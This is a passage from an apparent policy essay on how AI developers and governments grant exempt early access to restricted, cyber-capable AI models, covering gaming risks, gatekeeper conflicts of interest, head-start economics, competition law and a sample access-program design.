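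Companies that help write a threshold know where their own product will fall. EcoHealth's proposal is the best documented case because the letters are public. Yew and colleagues give a commercial example from outside the eight cases. Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Workday could then argue that software that only gathers signals for a recruiter isn't covered. Companies often understand their products better than legislators do, so the wording might be sensible as well as convenient.

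Using contacts is the strategy firms have most visibly tried. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic added about 150 organizations near the end of that period, though it isn't public whether any of them had lobbied. A power station operator that calls Anthropic to explain its needs is doing what a good applicant should, so lobbying is a problem only if applicants with contacts do better than strangers with equally strong cases.

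The lack of proven gaming could mean that it is rare or that firms hide it well. Another explanation is that many exemptions already suit large, established companies, so those companies have nothing to disguise. The firms that narrowly miss qualifying have a reason to pretend they qualify, but researchers and journalists have paid them less attention.

### Private and public gatekeepers

Private gatekeepers have generally admitted firms faster than governments have. Anthropic quadrupled the number of organizations in Glasswing within two months of announcing it. Each company that wanted Validated End-User status needed the unanimous approval of a government committee, and the criteria for trusted partners are still not public six months after Executive Order 14409. The government did act quickly in June, approving more than 100 organizations for Mythos 5 two weeks after restricting the model,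 but many of them were reportedly in Glasswing already, so the government was building on Anthropic's vetting.

A private gatekeeper has a conflict of interest because it also has a product to sell. Axios pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous hacking capabilities from criminals while making money from those capabilities. Anthropic seems to have seen some need for independence. In April it suggested that an independent outside body "might be the ideal home" for large security projects like this in the medium term. In October the company was still deciding on applications itself, with the government's help for the top tier.

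Public gatekeepers have no product to protect, and the law often lets outsiders challenge them. The Copyright Office publishes petitions and takes comments from opponents, and EU countries must have transparent criteria for their sandboxes. The recent US decisions on frontier models offered much less transparency and recourse. The list of organizations approved for Mythos 5 is secret, and the executive order gives rejected firms no right to sue. The order's voluntary process could also "harden into de facto compliance expectations", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer that felt obliged to comply would then have no formal decision to appeal.

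As a result, a security firm can now learn more about how to join Anthropic's program than about how to become a trusted partner of the government. But Anthropic doesn't offer an independent appeal, and it reserves "sole discretion" to withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Programs also tend to be clearer about who gets access than about what happens afterward. Lavinda compared ten programs that give academics AI models or computing power, six of them run by AI developers. Nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't say how long access would last and seven reported no measure of use or results. AI-assisted coders working separately agreed on these counts. Without measures of use or results, even the gatekeeper can't show that an exemption served its purpose.

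Responsibility becomes harder to trace when a company and a government decide together. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a report that the UK AI Security Institute had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release testing for the first time. The institute had tested earlier models, so a lack of skill was unlikely to be the reason. Anthropic was coordinating access to Mythos 5.1 with the US government at the time, and such coordination makes it hard for an excluded organization to tell whose decision it needs to change.

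### Whether advantage simply follows competence

A firm can deserve special treatment and still pull further ahead of its competitors because of it. Defenders of these exemptions could argue that the favored firms are the ones best placed to reduce the risk. On this view, Microsoft got Mythos Preview because so many people depend on its software, and any commercial benefit is a side effect of a sensible choice. This is a serious objection to calling the advantage unfair, but the advantage would still exist.

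Glasswing is the best support for the objection. The partners found far more flaws after they got the model, and some of the benefit reached other firms. But Mosk compared firms that had the model with firms that lacked it. That comparison tests whether access helps, but it can't show whether Anthropic chose the right firms, because an excluded security vendor might have improved just as much with the same model.

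*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that the security value of a restriction depends on how long it delays each kind of actor, how useful the withheld capability is, and how much of the defense the admitted organizations cover. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first 50 organizations maintain 60 percent of the software that attackers might target, and the next 150 maintain another 15 percent. Each of the first 50 then adds 1.2 percentage points of coverage on average, while each of the next 150 adds only 0.1, so it makes sense to start with the largest organizations. Being "best placed" here largely means having the most users, so a gatekeeper that chooses well for safety will tend to choose the firms that already lead the market.

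The objection also holds where the entry condition measures the ability to reduce the risk, as with the registration of anthrax laboratories and the export exception for vulnerability disclosure. It holds partly for the first companies with Validated End-User status, because their import records were relevant evidence of reliability. The British sandbox supports a different part of the argument, since its firms were ahead before they entered, but that lead is weak evidence about whether they made anyone safer.

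The objection fails most clearly for Anthropic's limit on building rival models, which didn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The objection is also weaker for biology than for cybersecurity. GPT-Rosalind's first customers included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the nonprofit Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). These are very capable research organizations, but being good at finding drugs doesn't make them good at preventing misuse. Preferring American companies is a similarly crude way to select careful users. Outsiders can't test the government's approved lists while their members and criteria are secret.

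*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) states that the benefits of AI in cyber defense go to "those who can access, afford and operate the most capable systems". Of these three abilities, only operating the systems depends mainly on competence, and competence grows with access. A vendor's engineers who work with a restricted model for six months learn much more about it than a rival's engineers, who can only read about it. A gatekeeper that then compared the two firms might be right to pick the same one again, even if they had been equally good at the start.

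## How to design exemptions that resist gaming

A gatekeeper that keeps admitting firms it already knows may be choosing well, but outsiders can't tell, and the firms it rejects are left to guess that they need better contacts. Better rules can fix part of this, but they all have drawbacks. Most take time, and some slightly weaken security.

### An activity or a firm

A rule-maker can exempt everyone who does a certain activity, or only the firms it approves. Activity-based exemptions are easy to administer and give no firm much advantage over its rivals, as the export exception for vulnerability disclosure shows. They fail when protective and harmful uses look alike. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. In such cases, the developer has to know who is making the request.

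Approving firms solves that problem, but an approved firm may use its access for something else. A developer can limit this by approving each firm for a named activity, such as testing systems whose owners have agreed in writing. This is slower, since a firm with three lines of work needs three approvals. It is worth the trouble when the activity leaves little evidence, as when someone designs a molecule on a laptop, which may leave no visible trace for years. An activity rule is probably enough for reporting software flaws, because the software's maker can check each report.

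### Criteria for choosing firms

Published criteria let a refused firm see what it lacks and let outsiders notice when a gatekeeper ignores its own rules. But they also show dishonest applicants what to imitate. A developer can reduce that risk by publishing its requirements while keeping secret how it detects lies, such as which records it checks.

Public criteria can still favor the wrong firms. A 2025 framework for "differential access" (giving defenders better AI hacking tools than attackers can get) proposes scoring each organization on maturity, meaning how well it protects itself and how ready it is to use AI, and on criticality, meaning how much the digital world or essential services depend on it. Under the framework, every recipient should have at least moderate security, a way to monitor its use of the model, a record of resolving incidents, and no history of malicious behavior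 or major regulatory violations.

Beyond that minimum, the framework gives priority to "keystone defenders", which score high on both measures, and to operators such as power companies, which are critical but need help to use the tools. Capable but less critical defenders, such as independent researchers, come next and would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

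These criteria are sensible if safety is the only concern. The framework's main examples of keystone defenders are Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco, and all of them were in Project Glasswing at its launch, with the Linux Foundation representing Linux. Anyone who ranked organizations by scale would come up with a similar list, so the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic used the framework.

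These criteria have a serious weakness for competition. They measure criticality partly by market share and revenue, so firms that already lead their markets get the better tool. In the framework's sample scheme, major security vendors get the full model with minimal safeguards, while smaller vendors and startups get a more restricted version. The reasons given are that smaller firms often have weaker controls and that there are too many to vet easily. Those are good reasons to test a firm's controls, but not to judge it by size instead. Requiring a record of resolved incidents also penalizes new firms that haven't had any.

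The criteria also omit what an applicant would gain commercially. The framework encourages recipients to turn their access into products, which is the main form of carry-over. It does warn that unclear or unfair tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and invite lawsuits.

A developer could keep most of the safety benefit by using maturity to decide who is eligible and criticality only to decide who goes first. It could also measure criticality by how many important systems run a firm's software rather than by the firm's revenue. If vetting takes a week, a small vendor with good controls should start a few weeks after its large rival instead of six months after.

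### Checking purpose before and after admission

Most gatekeepers check an applicant's purpose by asking the applicant to state it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a stricter principle for sorting AI systems into tiers of access. A regulator would compare a developer's declared purpose for a system with evidence of what the system can do, and would audit both. The declared purpose could move the system into a stricter tier but never into a looser one. If the same principle were applied to people who want access, writing "research" on a form would not be enough. Applicants would have to provide evidence of the code they maintain, the client who hired them or the laboratory where they work.

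Checks before admission can't catch a firm that changes its plans afterward. A vendor that wanted to fix its own code in April may be building a product by July. The gatekeeper can catch some of these changes by comparing the firm's logs with its stated plan and by counting results, such as flaws reported and patched. Low counts are a reason to ask questions, but they don't prove dishonesty, because well-written software has fewer flaws to find.

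Checking applicants before admission delays their access by days. A developer can shorten the wait by giving a new applicant a weaker tier immediately and the stronger one after the check. Checking afterward reduces a firm's privacy, because the logs show its unpatched flaws and perhaps its product plans to a developer that may compete with it. An outside auditor could hold the logs instead, but thieves could then target the auditor as well.

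### Limiting what firms carry over

Many programs try to keep out pretenders by making it harder to qualify, which can backfire. Suppose a real defender gains 5 from using a restricted model for safety and 2 from carry-over, while a pretender gains nothing from safety and 10 from carry-over. If the total burden of qualifying, including fees and paperwork, is 8, the pretender will still apply but the defender won't.

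| | Defender | Pretender |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from safety use | 5 | 0 |
| Gain from carry-over | 2 | 10 |
| Net gain with a fee of 8 | −1 | +2 |
| Net gain with a fee of 3 and 90 percent of carry-over blocked | +2.2 | −2 |

The fee of 8 drives out the defender and keeps the pretender. No fee alone can deter the pretender and keep the defender, because the pretender will pay up to 10 and the defender only up to 7. Blocking carry-over helps because it reduces the pretender's gain much more than the defender's. Once the program blocks more than 37.5 percent of carry-over, some fee will deter the pretender and keep the defender. With a fee of 3, the program has to block more than 70 percent.

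A limit on carry-over works only if the gatekeeper can observe carry-over. If nobody can enforce the limit, it mostly hurts those who obey it. Suppose the rules forbid 90 percent of carry-over, but the pretender hides enough that the program blocks only 30 percent. The pretender then earns 7 − 3 = 4, while the defender, who obeys, earns 2.2.

Some carry-over is fairly easy to observe. Logs can show whether a firm fed its product code or marketing plans into the model, and customers can see a new feature. A company with 5,000 engineers can also put a separate team on the exempt work and keep that team away from product development for a while, but this is close to impossible for a company with five.

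What engineers learn about using the model is almost impossible to observe, so a duty to share it works better than a ban. If every member has to publish its methods after 30 days, such as how it prompted the model and weeded out false alarms, competitors can learn them too. But writing up the methods takes time, some firms will leave out the best parts, and details of unpatched flaws have to stay secret.

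Blocking carry-over also has a downside for the public, because a product built on the restricted model might protect people who can't use the model directly. A temporary ban on such products is therefore usually better than a permanent one.

Fees can also keep out applicants whose work mainly benefits others. The example doesn't show this because it counts only the defender's own gain of 5. A volunteer who maintains a free software library used by millions of people may gain almost nothing personally, so even a fee of 3 would keep that volunteer out. A program could waive the fee for applicants with nothing to sell, or take a deposit and return it when the member reports its results.

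### How long the head start should last

An end date stops a temporary privilege from becoming permanent. A fixed date is predictable but may arrive while defenders are still patching. A date that depends on an event, such as a rival's release of an equally capable model, matches the danger more closely, but people may dispute whether the event has happened. A fixed date that can be extended once, for published reasons, is a reasonable compromise.

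In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) studies how long the head start should be. He models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for. The policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small.

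The best level of liability depends on the length of the head start. A head start gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and liability gives it a reason to use that time. But an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws will hurry, so the bank may spend more on extra defense than the public saves in harm. It can therefore be best to make the bank pay for only part of the harm, even with a head start. As the head start gets longer, the best level of liability stays the same or rises, because the attacker is still locked out while the bank works. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best. Where broad access to the model is very valuable, though, a shorter head start with weaker liability may be better.

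In Gans's model, the best choice may be to withhold the AI model, stage access or release it immediately, depending on these costs. A much simpler calculation, which leaves out liability and the attacker's hurry, shows how each choice can be best. Suppose immediate release would cause $80 million of expected harm, and each month of exclusive access for defenders halves that harm.

| Value of broad access if it starts today | Cost of each month's delay | Best choice | Net value |
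|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million | Withhold, since every release date loses money | $0 |
| $60 million | $5 million | Stage access, with a head start of three or four months | $35 million |
| $200 million | $60 million | Release immediately | $120 million |

Gans finds that when AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the exclusive period doesn't necessarily get longer.

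*Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a condition for a head start to be useful: the chosen defenders must finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. In its model, the chance of this is

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The paper's baseline assumption for λ is 0.95, so a sophisticated attacker needs a little over a year on average. If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4), a three-month head start succeeds 57 percent of the time, a six-month one 74 percent and a full year 80 percent. If defenders need only one month (μ = 12), the three-month head start succeeds 89 percent of the time. Helping members patch faster can therefore achieve more than quadrupling their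 head start.

The paper's baseline also assumes that defenders left out of the program take about 1.4 years to find a substitute, longer than attackers take. These assumptions are not measurements, but if they are roughly right, a long restriction hurts excluded defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that defenders should get a model first. In its game, where patching a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it, giving both sides the same better model doesn't help the defender, because the outcome depends on the capability gap between them. The researchers used a panel of language models to estimate each side's capability, so the numbers deserve less confidence than the reasoning.

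Gans's model has a single bank, and the game in *The Oracle's Gambit* has a single defender. Both support keeping attackers out for a while, but neither gives a reason to exclude a rival security vendor that could use the AI model just as safely.

### Small applicants and appeals

European lawmakers complained in May that Anthropic had left the EU out. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that the company might be trying to minimize "leak risk and bureaucratic drag". The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* also quotes him contrasting the UK AI Security Institute, which has a proven track record, with the EU's AI Office, "an unknown quantity". This is a fair reason for caution, but new applicants have to be admitted somewhere before they can build a track record.

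A developer could admit small applicants that lack the necessary controls by running a secure online workspace where they use the model under supervision. If the workspace cost $400,000 a year and 40 small firms shared it, that would be $10,000 each. But it would attract attackers, since one break-in could expose the unpatched flaws of all 40. Alternatively, a university or trade association could vouch for its members. This is cheaper, but a careless sponsor could let in many bad applicants at once.

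Appeals correct mistakes and make favoritism riskier. A developer can let a refused firm reapply, or have a second reviewer on its own staff or an outside reviewer reconsider the decision. Only outside review helps much if the firm suspects the developer of protecting its own product. Reviewing appeals takes a modest amount of time. If a program refuses 200 of 1,000 applications and a quarter of the refused firms appeal, 50 appeals at six hours each take 300 hours.

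The harder problem is how much to tell a firm about why it was refused. The firm needs to know whether it failed on identity, controls or evidence of its work, but a detailed explanation also helps a criminal improve the next application. The developer could give the applicant the general reason and show the full file only to the reviewer. Officials might refuse to share classified information with the reviewer, though, and then the appeal would mean little.

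### The grantor's commercial interest

Developers already refuse customers for openly commercial reasons. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off a start-up that had built a coding app on Claude when OpenAI was about to buy the start-up in April 2025. Anthropic was preparing to sell its own coding tool to the same kinds of customers. Anthropic didn't present the cutoff as a safety measure, but the case shows why a developer that controls a safety exemption might be tempted to use it against competitors.

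Toh and Jain weigh the trade-off between fast developers and slower regulators, and prefer an independent body that certifies each decision against published evidence. This body would need experts who understand the model, many of whom work for developers. Developers could also influence the body if they funded it.

The outside body would have less work if it received only the applications in which the developer has a conflict of interest. A hospital's request doesn't threaten Anthropic's business, so Anthropic's staff can decide it. A company that sells a code scanner competes with Claude Security, so somebody else should decide its request. Anthropic would still explain the technical risks to whoever decides.

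If outside vendors can't sell products built on the restricted model until a certain date, the developer should have to hold back its own until the same date. This delays a useful product, but it gives the developer a reason to finish vetting the vendors.

### What competition law can do

In the United States, a refused firm that sues has a poor chance of winning. Brookings explains that a company, even a monopolist, can often lawfully refuse to deal with a competitor. It supports a new rule against unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers, but considers Congress unlikely to pass one. Such a rule could work well for safety exemptions if customers needed similar security controls to count as "similarly situated". A developer could then turn away a careless vendor, but could not refuse a careful one just for being a rival.

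In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. A dominant company can break the law by refusing to make its platform work with another company's app, but security can justify the refusal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). The company has to prove that justification, as Luther's *ECJ facilitates enforcement of claims of app providers against dominant platforms* notes. Otherwise it must provide access within a reasonable time, though it may be able to charge for it. If the company built the asset solely for its own use, the rival faces a stricter test and must show that access is indispensable, according to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025). A developer that has already given 50 outside organizations access to its model would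 probably struggle to claim that it built the model only for itself.

This ruling would still be difficult to use against an AI developer. The developer must be dominant, and Anthropic had about 40 percent of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Google sharing most of the rest. The court also accepted threats to the platform's own security as a justification. A hacking model endangers other people's systems, and a judge would have to decide whether that counts. In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, Zapata Sevilla wants courts to force developers to share their models only under strict conditions, partly to protect investment in a new market. Zapata Sevilla expects access disputes mainly over broad, frontier models and sees little need to intervene where a good alternative exists.

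Competition cases also tend to take years, while head starts last months, so the law is more useful as a threat than as a remedy. A developer that might have to prove its safety reasons to a judge will want to write them down when it refuses someone. Published criteria and recorded reasons make that proof easier for an honest developer and harder for a dishonest one.

Some developers cite safety as a reason to exempt them from competition law. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to let rival laboratories discuss safety and a slower pace of development. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, giving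 a personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

The request also has support. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust cases may prevent useful cooperation even if the fear is mistaken. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks laboratories already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By October, companies were seeking a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called their bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

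An exemption for named activities would resist gaming better than a broad one. Felstead lists possible forms of cooperation that include sharing accident reports, testing each other's models and agreeing to pause development. Sharing an accident report does little harm to competition, but a joint pause restricts what the companies sell, so it needs an end date, an outside supervisor and much stronger evidence of danger. Similarly, for trusted access, developers could safely agree on how to check an applicant's identity, but an agreement about which security vendors to refuse could shut a firm out of the whole market.

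### Audits and revocation

Without audits, an exemption depends on the holder's honesty, and the holder has little reason to stay honest if nobody can revoke it. In the screening example, the pretender that hid most of its carry-over earned 4. If auditors catch one such firm in five, the penalty has to exceed 20 to make the deception unprofitable. Losing access late in the program is a much smaller penalty, because the pretender has already had most of the benefit. The program therefore needs a further penalty, such as exclusion from later programs or repayment of subsidies.

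Random audits are fairer than audits triggered by complaints, because competitors can file complaints to harass each other. But random audits waste more effort, since most will find nothing. A developer that suspects a leak should cut off access immediately, but an outside reviewer should then check the decision quickly. Otherwise the developer could falsely claim to suspect a leak in order to cut off a rival at a convenient moment.

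### A program for a model that finds software flaws

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Suppose a developer has a new model that is about as dangerous. It expects rivals to catch up within a year and gives defenders 120 days. Both time periods are invented.

| Safeguard | What the program does | Cost in speed | Cost in security |
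|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and activity | Approves each member for fixing its own code or testing consenting clients | A few extra days for firms that do both | Members can't help with urgent work outside their approval |
| Published criteria | Admits the 40 most depended-on software makers on day 1 and takes applications from day 15 | Two weeks to write the criteria before launch | Impostors learn what to imitate |
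| Checks on purpose | Confirms identity and evidence of work, then compares logs with plans every month | Ten working days per application | Stolen logs would reveal unpatched flaws |
| Limits on carry-over | Bans new products built on the model until day 120, including the developer's own, and makes members share methods after 30 days | Up to four months' delay for useful products | Customers who need a finished product stay exposed longer |
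| End date | Opens the model to the public on day 120, with safeguards, unless an outside panel approves one 60-day extension | Four to six months' wait for the public | Some flaws will still be unpatched |
| Route for small firms | Provides a shared secure workspace and waives the deposit | About a month to build before launch | One break-in could expose many firms |
| Appeals | Lets an outside reviewer decide within ten working days | About 300 hours of reviewers' time | Even short explanations help impostors a little |
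| Conflicts of interest | Sends applications from the developer's competitors to the outside panel | Up to another week for those firms | More people learn sensitive details |
| Audits and revocation | Audits 20 random members and reviews every suspension within five days | Two or three days of work for each audited firm | A mistaken suspension interrupts repairs |

An eight-person firm that tests hospital networks might apply on day 15 and get access on day 29, four weeks after a large competitor in the first group. At the $3 million a month that the fictitious firm in the first section earned from a head start, those four weeks would be worth about $2.8 million to the competitor. If the limits on carry-over block 90 percent of that, the competitor would keep about $280,000. If the small firm also competes with the developer's own products, it might have to wait another week.

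Two weeks is far too long for a company under attack. The program could confirm the company's identity by phone, give it three days of access, and do the full check afterward. An impostor might use those three days to attack someone, so emergency access should be limited to the shared workspace, with a person watching.

A company that only pretended to do safety work would gain less from this program than from the real ones so far. It could claim to test clients, but it would need a client's written consent, and the logs would probably show if it was building a product instead. It couldn't sell that product before day 120, when competitors could start building theirs. Its engineers would still have had up to 13 weeks of practice with the model, which an audit couldn't undo. The duty to share methods would spread some of that knowledge to competitors, but the end date would limit its value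 more.
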